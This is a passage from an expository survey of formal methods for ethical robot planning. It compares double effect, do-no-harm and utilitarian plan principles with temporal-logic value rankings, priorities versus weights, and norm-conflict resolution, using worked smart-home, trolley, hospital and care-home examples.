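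| Condition | Published model | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | holds (both actions are 0) | holds |
| 2. No bad consequence intended | fails (*lights_on* is −1) | holds (both intended consequences are 0) |
| 3. Good consequence intended | fails (the highest is 0) | fails |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | fails (*lights_on* causes safety) | holds |
| 5. Positive total | holds (10 − 1 = 9) | holds |

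The house still does not evacuate, because the evacuation attempt has no good intended consequence. Adding *people_are_safe* to the attempt's intended consequences fixes this, and all five conditions then hold as worded. However, Dennis and Fisher's formula for condition 2 requires intended consequences to have strictly positive values, while their wording also allows zero. The repaired model would still fail under the formula, because the intended consequence *lights_on* is neutral.

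The repair also depends on where the modeller places electricity use in the causal order. A lamp has to draw current before it gives light, so one could just as reasonably make *resources_used* a cause of *lights_on*. It would then be a bad means again, and condition 4 would fail. The underlying problem is that condition 4 excludes any bad means, however small. Using a trivial amount of electricity rules out the rescue just as a death would, no matter how many people the rescue saves.

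Such a veto can be dangerous, because JUNO does nothing when it finds no permissible action. Dennis and colleagues proved by model checking that their utilitarian and Kantian agents eventually try to evacuate whenever they believe there is a fire, but they did not report such a proof for double effect.

The model's definition also allows only one action per option, although Dennis and Fisher count "doing both" among the options. No choice of ethical theory can solve this problem. If the house only switches on the lights, nobody tells the residents to leave, and if it only calls an evacuation, they cannot see the way out. The house needs a plan that does both in the right order.

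### From one action to a whole plan

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend HERA's approach to plans. Their actions have preconditions and effects, and their models can also include events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, such as a tram moving along its track. Every action and fact has a utility, and the utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts. They define six principles:

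- **Deontology** permits a plan if none of its actions has negative utility.
- **Utilitarianism** permits a plan if no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state.
- **Do no harm** permits a plan if every bad fact in the final state would still be there whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out.
- **The Asimovian principle** permits a plan if no other plan would avoid any of the bad facts in its final state.
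- **Do no instrumental harm** permits a plan if no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
- **Double effect** permits a plan that satisfies both deontology and do no instrumental harm, has at least one good fact and no bad fact in its goal, and ends in a state with positive utility.

The utilitarian principle is strict because it compares a plan's outcome with all reachable states, including those that do not achieve the agent's goal. A robot's plan for serving tea is therefore impermissible if the robot could have done more good by not serving tea.

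The plan-based version of double effect takes the agent's intentions from its goal, which is convenient because every planner has one. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) represents intentions separately from utilities and gives an example of why this can matter. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Only the other car complies with double effect. A test based on goals would separate the two cars only if the dog's death appeared in the goal of the car that intends it.

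### Two verdicts on pulling a lever

The principles lead to different judgments even for a plan with one action. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. The bystander's goal is that the five survive. Their survival is worth +5 and their deaths −5, while the one person's survival is worth +1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever is neutral in itself.

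If the bystander pulls the lever at time 0, the tram enters the side track at time 1 and kills the man at time 2. The final state then has a utility of 5 − 1 = 4, compared with 1 − 5 = −4 if the bystander does nothing.

The principle of do no harm forbids the plan because the man's death is a bad fact in the final state, and leaving out the pull would have avoided it. The principle of double effect permits the plan because the pull is neutral, the goal is good, the total is positive, and the death is not a means to the goal. To check the last condition, we delete the death from the effects of the tram's movement and run the plan again. The five people still survive because the tram is on the other track, so the death is only a side effect.

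In the footbridge version, the agent can stop the tram only by pushing a large man into its path, and the model gives pushing a utility of −1. If we delete the man's death on the track from the effects of the push, he stays on the bridge and the tram kills the five. The doctrine of double effect therefore forbids the push, both because his death is a means of saving the five and because pushing is bad in itself.

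| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Complexity of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permitted | forbidden | polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | permitted | permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian principle | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
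| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |

The Asimovian principle also forbids doing nothing in both cases, since acting would have saved the five. It therefore gives the agent no permissible plan.

### Which action did the harm?

Several actions in a plan may contribute to a harm, so the but-for test needs a rule about what to leave out. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a plan lights a room with both an electric lamp and a candle so that an object becomes visible. The object stays visible if either light is removed, so the test shows that the lighting mattered only when both are removed. But removing every occurrence of an effect can also mislead. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp's final state unchanged, while removing one changes it. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider every subset of the actions, or of the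 occurrences of an effect.

If leaving out one action makes a later one impossible, the counterfactual test skips the later action and continues with the rest of the plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had sketched a simpler test for planners, in which one effect is a means to another if some action requires the first and a later action produces the second. In an earlier workshop version of the plan paper, Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and serving Alice comes later, so the simpler test wrongly counts Bob's wish for tea as a means to Alice's having some. Under the counterfactual test it is not a means, because Alice would still get her tea if Bob had not wanted any.

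Considering every subset also makes the "do no harm" principle quite strict. Suppose a harm exists at the start, one action removes it, and a later action brings it back. The final state is no worse than the initial one, but the plan is impermissible because the agent could have avoided the harm by leaving out the later action.

"Do no harm" might seem the stricter principle, but it can permit an action that "do no instrumental harm" forbids, because its test leaves out whole actions while the other test deletes single effects. Suppose one action flips a switch and also cuts off someone's heating. An automatic system then achieves the robot's goal if both or neither of these things has happened, but not if only one has, and it cuts off the heating in any case. "Do no harm" permits the action, because the heating would have gone off without it. But if we delete only the action's effect on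 the heating, the robot misses its goal, so the loss of heating counts as a means and "do no instrumental harm" forbids the action.

The number of subsets explains the complexity results. A plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576 subsets, which a computer can try quickly, but a plan with 60 has more than 10¹⁸. The class co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a list of actions whose omission would have avoided the harm. Such a list is easy to check but may be hard to find. Lindner and colleagues prove this by encoding a standard logic puzzle as a plan, so that choosing which actions to omit amounts to choosing a solution to the puzzle.

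To check a plan against deontology, a program only has to examine each action once. Utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle are harder to check because they require comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done. The program has to solve a new planning problem to find out whether a better state is reachable.

### Finding permissible plans

A robot that can only judge plans may have to reject many before it finds an acceptable one. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, change the planning problem so that an ordinary planner produces permissible plans directly. For deontology, they delete all the bad actions. For utilitarianism, they set the best conceivable final state as the goal, then the next best, and so on until the planner can reach one. This search could take a very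 long time if the model has many facts.

For do no harm, they use a simpler test of causation. A plan causes a harm if the harm is present at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. They add a marker for each harm, which becomes true when an action produces the harm and false when an action removes it. The new goal requires each harm to be either absent or unmarked. This avoids the search through subsets, but it can change the verdict. Throwing the man off the sinking boat now counts as causing his death, even though he would have drowned anyway. Many people would probably agree. But the simpler test covers only the direct effects of actions, so the modeller has to write the death on the side track into the effects of pulling the lever.

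Their system also explains its verdicts. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is enough to make it impermissible, but the agent has to avoid both to make it permissible. The explanation has to distinguish these two kinds of reason, or a user might remove one bad action and expect the plan to be permissible.

All of these methods rely on someone to decide which facts and actions are bad, and how bad. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to draft these judgements. The user supplies a planning problem and broad principles, such as beneficence or privacy, and the model proposes specific rules. The user edits these and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The model then turns the rules into code, which the user reviews, and another program converts the code into action costs for an ordinary planner. In an evaluation with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B,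 a much weaker model than today's best, code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. Action costs do not rule out serious violations as a veto would, so a planner that minimises total cost may accept one to avoid many small ones.

### What the final state leaves out

The six principles evaluate only a plan's final state and the utilities of its actions. For example, we can treat the smart home as a planning problem, with safety as the goal and the original utility of −1 for *lights_on*. Double effect forbids the plan "switch on the lights, evacuate", because the lights are still on at the end and were a means to safety. But it permits "switch on the lights, evacuate, switch off the lights", even though this plan uses the same means, because the final state contains no bad fact. By the same reasoning, a robot could lock a resident in a room to get the cleaning done, as long as it unlocked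 the door afterwards.

The order of the actions can also matter without affecting any verdict. Suppose a care robot has to clean a patient's walking frame and water ten plants, and the patient is stranded in a chair while the frame is away. After taking the frame, the robot can clean and return it before watering the plants, or it can water all the plants first. Both plans contain the same actions and end in the same state, so all six principles give them the same verdict, although the patient is stranded for two steps in the first plan and twelve in the second.

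Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do take duration into account, by giving each fact a utility at each moment and summing these utilities up to a chosen time limit. However, their formula evaluates one action at a time, and it counts every moment up to the limit against the action that starts a harm, even if a later action ends the harm sooner. Taking the frame would fail this test under either plan. If we instead add up the results for all the actions in a plan, returning the frame cancels the harm counted for the remaining moments. With −1 for each step the patient is stranded, the two plans' totals are −2 and −12.

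Lindner and colleagues instead suggest adding special "harm facts" that become true when a harm occurs and stay true forever. With a fact *was_stranded*, the patient's wait would show up in the final state, but in the same way for both plans. The do-no-harm principle would now forbid both, since the robot could have left the frame where it was. To distinguish two steps from twelve, the modeller would have to add facts that count the steps.

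## How can values be written as temporal formulas and used to rank plans?

A temporal formula can tell the two walking-frame plans apart without extra facts that count the steps. Suppose the patient should never be without the frame for more than two steps in a row:

G(stranded → (X ¬stranded ∨ XX ¬stranded))

The formula requires that whenever the patient is stranded, the wait ends within two steps. It holds if the robot cleans and returns the frame first, and fails if the robot waters the ten plants first. It also fails if the plan ends with the patient still in the chair, because "next" is false at the last position.

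In the 2022 planning framework by Grandi and colleagues, each ethical requirement, or value, is an LTLf formula that a trace either satisfies or violates. The planner looks for a plan whose trace best satisfies the values, given their priorities. Many values require that something never happen or that it happen at some point. In a short workshop version, their examples are that humans must not be harmed (G ¬harmed) and that the dog should be taken for a walk (F walked). Values can also express conditional duties. For example, G(called → F alerted) requires that whenever a patient calls, the robot alerts a nurse then or later.

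### From actions to a trace

An action theory describes what each action does. For every action *a* and proposition *p*, it contains two conditions on the current state. If γ⁺(*a*, *p*) holds, the action makes *p* true, and if γ⁻(*a*, *p*) holds, it makes *p* false. If both conditions hold, or neither does, *p* keeps its truth value. The hospital robot's theory has six entries:

| Action | Makes true | Makes false |
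|---|---|---|
| move | *destination*, if ¬blocked | |
| ask | *delayed*, always | *blocked*, if blocked |
| horn | *annoyed*, always; *dangerous*, if theatre | *blocked*, if blocked |

All other conditions are ⊥, so they never hold. The robot can attempt any action at any time, but if it tries to move while someone is in the way, nothing changes.

For a set of formulas Σ, Sat(Σ, π, *s*₀, γ) is the subset that holds at position 0 of the single trace that the plan π generates from the starting state *s*₀ under the action theory γ. We can shorten this to Sat(Σ, π) because the starting state and action theory stay fixed when we compare plans.

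The action theory can also make up for limits on what LTLf can express. De Giacomo and Vardi show that LTLf cannot express certain regular patterns, such as a requirement to check on a patient at every other step that leaves the steps in between free. They propose a richer logic, LDLf, in which satisfiability checking remains PSPACE-complete. In a planning problem, the designer can instead add a proposition *odd* that every action flips, by setting γ⁺(*a*, odd) = ¬odd and γ⁻(*a*, odd) = odd. The formula G(¬odd → checking) then expresses the requirement.

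### Comparing plans by inclusion or by number

A value base is a list of sets of values, (Ω₁, …, Ωₘ), ordered from most to least important. Grandi and colleagues define two lexicographic orderings on plans.

- In the qualitative ordering, π₂ is better than π₁ if, at the first level where their sets of satisfied values differ, Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) is a proper subset of Sat(Ωₖ, π₂).
- In the quantitative ordering, π₂ is better than π₁ if, at the first level where they satisfy different numbers of values, π₂ satisfies more.

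Plans that do not differ at any level are equally good. The quantitative ordering is in effect the rule ETHAN uses, because satisfying more of a fixed set of values means violating fewer.

The childcare robot shows how the orderings differ. Suppose it has only one toy to give. The value base in Grandi and colleagues' 2023 paper has two values at level 1: that Adam ends up with a toy and that Beth does. The ban on taking toys is at level 2, and equality is at level 3.

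| Plan | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the toy to Adam | {Adam has one} | satisfied | violated |
| Give the toy to Beth | {Beth has one} | satisfied | violated |
| Keep the toy | ∅ | satisfied | satisfied |

Keeping the toy is worse than either alternative under both orderings, because the empty set is a proper subset of the other two sets and contains fewer values. The qualitative ordering cannot compare the two gifts, because neither {Adam has one} nor {Beth has one} includes the other. The quantitative ordering ranks the gifts as equally good, because each satisfies one value at level 1 and they tie at the lower levels. This ordering can compare any two plans, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

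The difference between "incomparable" and "equally good" matters in practice if we add a fourth level, on which the robot should avoid crossing the room. If Beth is sitting next to the robot, the quantitative ordering now favours giving her the toy. The qualitative ordering still does not rank the two gifts, because its comparison stops at level 1. Letting convenience break the tie is harmless here, but it would be less so if level 1 contained a duty to keep a promise and a duty to fetch medicine, and the robot could fulfil only one. Grandi and colleagues note that incomparability can be useful in ethical dilemmas. A designer could treat it as a signal to ask a person.

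A plan that is better than another in the qualitative ordering is also better in the quantitative one, because a proper subset always has fewer members. The qualitative ordering therefore never ranks any plan above one that is best in the quantitative ordering.

The inclusion has to be proper, however. The symbol printed in the workshop version by Grandi and colleagues also allows the sets to be equal. On a literal reading, any two plans that tie at level 1 are equally good, so the lower levels never matter.

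Both orderings also depend on how the designer divides requirements into formulas. Suppose we replace the two values at level 1 with a single value, that both children end up with a toy. This is logically equivalent to the conjunction of the two values, but no plan can satisfy it because there is only one toy. All three plans now tie at levels 1 and 2, and equality decides at level 3, so the robot keeps the toy and both children go without. Anyone who reviews a value base should therefore check how the requirements are divided into formulas, as well as what the formulas require.

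### Desires and the degree of morality

A delivery robot also has goals, which Grandi and colleagues represent as a separate set of formulas, Ω_D, called desires. They add a number μ, the agent's degree of morality, which can be any whole number from 1 to *m* + 1 if the value base has *m* levels. The desires become level μ of a new value base, and the values that were at level μ or at lower-priority levels move down by one. A lower μ therefore gives the desires a higher priority.

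The hospital robot has two levels of values and two desires:

- Ω₁ = {G ¬dangerous}
- Ω₂ = {G ¬annoyed}
- Ω_D = {F destination, F(destination ∧ ¬delayed)}

Someone is standing in its way, far from the operating theatre. The plan "ask, then move" gives the trace we have already seen, in which the robot arrives late. The plan "horn, then move" gives this one:

{blocked} → *horn* → {annoyed} → *move* → {annoyed, destination}

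If the same thing happens near the theatre, *theatre* is true throughout, and sounding the horn also makes *dangerous* true.

| Formula | Ask, then move (anywhere) | Horn, then move (far from theatre) | Horn, then move (near theatre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬dangerous | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| G ¬annoyed | satisfied | violated | violated |
| F destination | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
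| F(destination ∧ ¬delayed) | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

With μ = 3, the desires are compared last. When the robot is far from the theatre, the plans tie on danger, and asking wins at level 2 because it annoys nobody, so the robot's punctuality is not considered.

With μ = 2, which might represent an urgent delivery to an ongoing operation, the desires come before the value of not annoying people. The plans still tie at level 1. At level 2, the asking plan satisfies only F destination, which is a proper subset of the two desires the horn plan satisfies, so the robot sounds the horn.

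Near the theatre, the horn plan violates G ¬dangerous at level 1, so with μ = 2 or μ = 3 the robot asks instead of sounding the horn. With μ = 1 it would sound the horn even there, because the desires would outrank safety. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend limiting this robot to μ = 2 or μ = 3.

Only *ask* and *horn* remove the person from the robot's path, so every plan that reaches the destination causes either a delay or annoyance. Changing the priorities can only change which of these the robot accepts. The ranking also depends only on what the formulas express. If the robot asks the person to move, stands idle for a hundred steps and then moves, it satisfies the same formulas as if it had moved at once, so the two plans rank equally.

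The name "degree of morality" is a little misleading in this example. A robot that hurries blood to a patient on the operating table is hardly less moral than one that avoids annoying a visitor. Its designer could instead treat the urgent delivery as a value in its own right, and place this formula between the two existing levels:

urgent → F(destination ∧ ¬delayed)

When *urgent* is false at the start, every plan satisfies the formula, and the robot asks. When it is true, only the horn plan satisfies the formula, and the robot sounds the horn unless it is near the theatre. F destination remains at the bottom so that the robot does not just stay where it is. This reproduces the switch from μ = 3 to μ = 2 without a setting that someone could turn down to 1. However, μ has the advantage that an operator can change it for each task without rewriting formulas.

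### Priorities, weights and explanations

Some planning researchers give each value a numerical weight. Grandi and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, could never override an important one, such as safety.

Weights can provide the same guarantee if the list of values is fixed, because each value counts at most once, which limits the total for the lower levels. For the hospital robot with μ = 3, we can give each desire a weight of 1, not annoying people a weight of 3 and not causing danger a weight of 6, so that each value outweighs everything below it. Far from the theatre, asking scores 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 and the horn scores 6 + 2 = 8. But if somebody later adds three desires that only the horn plan satisfies, the horn plan wins by 11 to 10. The designer would have to recalculate the weights after every such change, whereas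 the lexicographic orderings need no adjustment.

Priorities also make a choice easier to explain. When one plan is better than another, a single level decides between them, so the explanation needs to name only the values on that level. If a nurse asks why the robot did not use its horn far from the theatre, it can answer that both plans were safe but the horn would have annoyed someone. Under the qualitative ordering, the rejected plan satisfies no value at the deciding level that the chosen plan violates. Under the quantitative ordering, the explanation may be less satisfying, because the robot may have to say that it gave up one value to satisfy two others of the same rank. If two plans are incomparable, the robot can only report which values each plan would sacrifice.

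Grandi and colleagues suggest that this simplicity could help the public accept ethical robots. That is plausible, but a short explanation only justifies choosing one plan over another. The person hearing it may still disagree with how the levels are ordered.

### Comparing two plans is easy, finding the best is not

A program can compare two plans in polynomial time by evaluating every value on both traces and going down the levels until it finds a difference. Grandi and colleagues' proof of this needs a small repair, because it evaluates φ U ψ by evaluating φ and ψ separately from each later position. Unless the program stores the results, a formula with twenty nested "untils" could require over a hundred billion evaluations on a twenty-step plan. The repair is to record each result in a table, as in the method described earlier. The table for this example has fewer than a thousand cells.

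Deciding whether a given plan has a better alternative of at most *k* steps is PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof relies on *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander 1994), which showed that deciding whether a planner can reach a goal in at most *k* steps is PSPACE-complete. Bylander's proof turns each possible step of a computation into an action, so finding a plan amounts to running the computation. This works even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, so limiting a robot to simple actions does not make the problem easy.

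Grandi and colleagues turn any such planning problem into an ethical one by making F ω, where ω is the goal, the only value. (They print the formula without the F, which would make it a statement about the starting state.) Given any plan that misses the goal, a better plan exists exactly when the goal is reachable within *k* steps. A fast test for better plans would therefore also solve the original planning problem quickly.

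If *k* is no larger than the rest of the input, the problem belongs to NP, the counterpart of co-NP in which every "yes" answer has a short proof. The better plan serves as the proof, since two plans are easy to compare. The problem is PSPACE-hard only because the shortest solutions to some planning problems are exponentially long. A program cannot store even one such plan in polynomial memory, so Grandi and colleagues' method of keeping two plans in memory at a time fails on those problems.

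Bylander describes a method that avoids storing plans. To check whether one state can lead to another within *N* steps, the program tries every possible halfway state and repeats the check on each half, so it stores only about log *N* states at once. This also works for temporal values if the program records which parts of the formulas hold in each state, so the PSPACE result still holds. A hospital robot with plans of a few dozen steps only has to solve the easier NP version, but no known method is fast in every case for that either.

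### An earlier planner for temporal preferences

Researchers had combined temporal formulas with priorities before, but for everyday preferences. In *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2006) plan an evening for Claire, who is tired and hungry and can cook, order a takeaway or go to a restaurant. Her preferences consist of alternative temporal formulas, each with a level of dissatisfaction. Eventually eating pizza has level 0, spaghetti 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. Claire can combine such preferences lexicographically or in other ways.

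In this earlier language, any two plans are comparable. Grandi and colleagues prefer to allow some plans to be incomparable, and they add that the language cannot represent a value base efficiently. Each priority level holds one preference, so a level with several equally important values would need a formula that spells out their combinations.

Grandi and colleagues left implementing their framework to future work, but Bienvenu and colleagues built a planner, PPLAN. After each action, it rewrites the preference formula to show what remains to be satisfied. It then gives each unfinished plan an optimistic score, which assumes that the remaining preferences will be satisfied wherever that is still possible, and extends the plan with the best score first. The same approach would suit ethical prohibitions. Once a plan has the robot sound its horn near the theatre, no continuation can satisfy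 G ¬dangerous, so the search would turn to other plans immediately.

In 56 of 60 versions of the dinner problem, PPLAN examined no more partial plans than a search that tries shorter plans first. On the first version, PPLAN examined 52 partial plans and the simpler search examined 432. PPLAN ran out of memory twice, but it solved all 60 versions when the researchers added common-sense rules, such as never driving twice in a row. PPLAN used a single score per plan. Bienvenu and colleagues say it would need a list of scores to handle lexicographic preferences.

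### What the framework assumes

Grandi and colleagues assume a single agent in a known environment that changes only when the agent acts. Its actions are instantaneous, happen one at a time and always have the predicted effects. In the hospital model, people always move when the robot asks them to. If a visitor is deaf or refuses, the robot's second action is still *move*. This has no effect in the model, but in a real corridor the robot might drive into the visitor. A plan is a fixed list of actions, so it cannot include checking first and asking again if necessary. In the multi-agent version they added in 2023, one agent's plan can lead to many traces, depending on what the others do.

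They also acknowledge that the framework is less suited to values that plans satisfy by degree. The formula for the walking frame permits a wait of two steps, but it treats waits of three and twelve steps as equally bad. A designer can approximate a scale by putting several formulas on the same level, with limits of two, five and ten steps. A wait of three steps then satisfies two of the formulas, and a wait of twelve satisfies none. Even the qualitative ordering can compare such waits, because any plan that meets a stricter limit also meets the looser ones. However, the wait now counts as three values, so in the quantitative ordering it can outweigh two others on the same level.

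Another option is to measure each requirement on a continuous scale while keeping their order of priority. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines the lexicographic order for lists of real numbers in which lower is better. Under that definition, a difference of 0.001 in the first number decides which list ranks better, however large the differences in the others. A robot might then take a much ruder route to shorten a patient's wait by a thousandth of a second. With yes-or-no values, a difference that small matters only if it crosses a threshold.

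## What should an agent do when its values conflict?

A robot most needs its values ranked when they conflict, meaning that no available plan satisfies all of them. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict, even if some of the values are practical, such as keeping doors shut.

In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, two obligations that an agent cannot fulfil together imply that everything is obligatory, as Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) explain in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. Temporal planning frameworks avoid this "normative explosion" because they use values to compare plans, not to derive new duties, but they still have to determine which values the agent should give up.

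### Three strengths of conflict

Grandi and colleagues define a conflict for a set of values, an action theory and a starting state. The three are in conflict if no plan of any length satisfies all the values. Some conflicts depend on the starting state and others do not:

- **From this starting state.** If someone is in the hospital robot's way, it cannot both avoid annoying people (G ¬annoyed) and arrive without delay (F(destination ∧ ¬delayed)). If the way is clear, it can do both.
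- **From every starting state.** Suppose a trainer wants the robot to practise getting a blocked path cleared, F(blocked ∧ F ¬blocked), with no delay and no annoyance. Asking always causes a delay and the horn always annoys someone, so the robot cannot do this from any starting state. A new action, such as flashing a light that people respond to at once, would remove the conflict.
- **By logic alone.** "Keep the door shut at all times" (G ¬open) and "air the room at some point" (F open) contradict each other, whatever the robot can do.

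Engineers can look for logical conflicts as soon as they have a list of values, and for the second kind once they have described the robot's actions. They may notice the first kind only when the robot is working.

The second definition is stricter than it looks, because it covers every combination of true propositions, including absurd ones. Suppose the childcare robot's world contains only one toy, so two children can never both have it. The model still includes a state in which both children hold that toy, and from there the robot can satisfy both values by doing nothing. Under this definition, the values therefore don't conflict unless the designer rules out such states.

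### Choosing what to give up

One response to a conflict is to "temporarily forget" some values until a plan can satisfy the rest. Grandi and colleagues call the remaining set a contraction. Every plan satisfies some set of values, even if it is empty, so every plan yields a contraction. A useful contraction gives up as little as possible, which can mean two things:

- A contraction is qualitatively minimal if no other contraction keeps all the same values and at least one more.
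- It is quantitatively minimal if no other contraction keeps a larger number of values.

We can apply these definitions to the hospital robot when someone blocks it near the operating theatre. We treat its two values and two desires as a single set of four: arriving, being punctual, avoiding danger and avoiding annoyance. Asking the person to move keeps all of these except punctuality, while sounding the horn keeps only arrival and punctuality. Neither option keeps everything the other does, so both are qualitatively minimal, but only asking is quantitatively minimal. Doing nothing avoids danger and annoyance, but it isn't minimal in either sense, because asking avoids both and also gets the robot to its destination.

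Counting favours the safer plan here only because the horn happens to violate two values. It doesn't help in an example from Grandi and colleagues, where a robot can satisfy only one of its two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". Each contraction keeps one value, so both are minimal in both senses, and minimality gives the robot no reason to prefer leaving the door open to killing someone.

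They therefore add levels of priority. With the ban on killing at level 1 and the door at level 2, only the first contraction is minimal relative to the value base. They also prove that a plan is unbeaten in the qualitative ordering exactly when the values it satisfies form a contraction that is minimal in this sense, so finding a best plan determines which values to set aside. Any contraction that is minimal relative to the value base is also qualitatively minimal, so priorities never make the robot give up a value needlessly.

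Values conflict when no plan satisfies all of them, and checking for this is PSPACE-complete. Grandi and colleagues' proof treats the values together as an ordinary planning goal, but such a goal describes only the final state, so the proof doesn't cover values about earlier states. De Giacomo and Vardi's translation of planning into LTLf covers those values too, because testing whether an LTLf formula is satisfiable also takes only polynomial memory.

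Checking that a contraction is qualitatively minimal is PSPACE-complete too. The program first confirms that some plan satisfies all the retained values. It then adds back each abandoned value in turn and confirms that this creates a conflict. If the robot has to act before the check finishes, it may violate a value before determining whether the violation was necessary.

### Testing priority against weights

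The main argument for strict priority is that it prevents any number of minor values from outweighing safety. But it also makes the smallest breach at a higher level outweigh any loss at a lower level, which is the main argument against it.

Suppose a robot gives out medicine in a care home, but the key to the medicine cabinet is in the bedroom of a resident who is asleep. The robot can enter uninvited and fetch the key, or it can wait until morning, in which case everyone misses their evening dose. One of its values is to respect privacy (G ¬intruded), and it has another for each resident who needs medicine (F medicated₁, F medicated₂ and so on).

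| Method | 1 resident needs medicine | 4 residents | 10 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy ranked above medicine | wait | wait | wait |
| Medicine ranked above privacy | fetch key | fetch key | fetch key |
| Same level, quantitative ordering | tie | fetch key | fetch key |
| Same level, qualitative ordering | incomparable | incomparable | incomparable |
| Weights of 5 for privacy and 1 per resident | wait (5 to 1) | wait (5 to 4) | fetch key (10 to 5) |

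If privacy always ranks first, the robot would wait even if a thousand residents needed medicine, and if medicine always ranks first, it would enter the bedroom to deliver a single vitamin tablet. Many people would want the decision to depend on how many residents need medicine and how badly they need it, and only the weights can take both into account.

A designer who prefers priorities can rank a threshold, such as "at least five of the ten residents receive their medicine", above privacy. Grandi and colleagues count the children's toys similarly, using formulas that list the possible combinations. Here the formula would list all 252 groups of five residents. With this threshold, the robot fetches the key when ten residents need medicine. But somebody has to foresee the problem and choose the threshold, and that choice is as much a judgement as choosing a weight.

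As in the one-toy example, the quantitative ordering's verdict also depends on how the designer divides requirements into formulas. Suppose we define an intrusion as entering a bedroom or searching through someone's belongings. "Never intrude" is then logically equivalent to "never enter" and "never search" together, and a designer could list these as two values. If fetching the key involves both, the results on a single level change:

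| Residents who need medicine | One privacy value | Two privacy values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1, tie | 2 to 1, wait |
| 2 | 2 to 1, fetch key | 2 to 2, tie |
| 3 | 3 to 1, fetch key | 3 to 2, fetch key |

Replacing the privacy formula with two new ones changes the number of lines in the value base, but not anyone's ethical views. The two plans remain incomparable under the qualitative ordering. With weights, the designer can divide the 5 points for privacy between the two new formulas, so a plan that violates both loses the same total as before.

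### Where weights come from and what they do

Software can already plan with weighted values. *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, by Juma, Hsu and McIlraith, translates a planning problem into logical clauses. Every solution must satisfy the hard clauses, which describe the starting state, the effects of actions and the goal. Each preference becomes a soft clause with a weight, and a solver looks for the solution whose satisfied preferences have the greatest total weight. In the paper's example, delivering a parcel on time has a weight of 10 and another preference has a weight of 5, so if the planner can satisfy only one, it delivers the parcel on time.

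Many solvers also need a weight for the hard clauses, which by convention exceeds the sum of all the soft weights. A program could set the weight of a safety value in the same way and update it whenever the list of values changes, so designers would not have to recalculate it. Making several values hard is riskier, because if two of them conflict, no solution exists and the robot has no plan.

The method can also find a conflict where a longer plan would satisfy all the robot's values. The solver looks for plans of a fixed length, and the planner then tries longer ones. Juma and colleagues note that if the planner stops at the first length that works, it might miss a better, longer plan. In the care home, a night nurse might have a spare key, but getting it might take two more steps. If the planner stopped early, the robot would enter the bedroom even though its values did not conflict. Juma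 and colleagues' planner also handles only preferences about the final state, so a formula such as G ¬intruded would need an extra proposition to record any intrusion.

Kasenberg and Scheutz apply weights directly to temporal formulas. At each step, their agent either keeps or suspends each norm, and each step of suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Their simulated vacuum robot has four norms: don't let humans come to harm (weight 40,000), don't get damaged (200), don't interrupt people who are talking (5) and keep the rooms clean (1).

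In one scenario, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, far less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot leaves the puddle and cleans up any mess in the other room in the meantime. In another scenario, broken glass could injure a person whom the robot cannot warn. The person has a 12.5% chance of entering the room at each step, so ignoring the glass carries a penalty of at least 5,001, compared with 200 for vacuuming it up. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass and damages itself.

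In a third scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass.

This last choice depends on the discount factor. If we raise it to 0.995, leaving the glass forever carries a penalty of 200 and the interruption 3.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Under a priority ordering with the same ranks, the robot would choose the warning with either discount factor, because avoiding damage ranks above politeness and cleaning. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

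These weights give human safety something like strict priority. With a discount factor of 0.99, violating the other three norms at every step forever would incur a total penalty of (200 + 5 + 1)/(1 − 0.99) = 20,600, about half the penalty for one certain injury now. The same isn't true among the lower-ranked norms, since constant interruptions would incur a total penalty of up to 500, more than the penalty for damage to the robot. Whether weights preserve an order of priority therefore depends on the numbers, and a designer should check each level separately.

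### Stating the second-best option in advance

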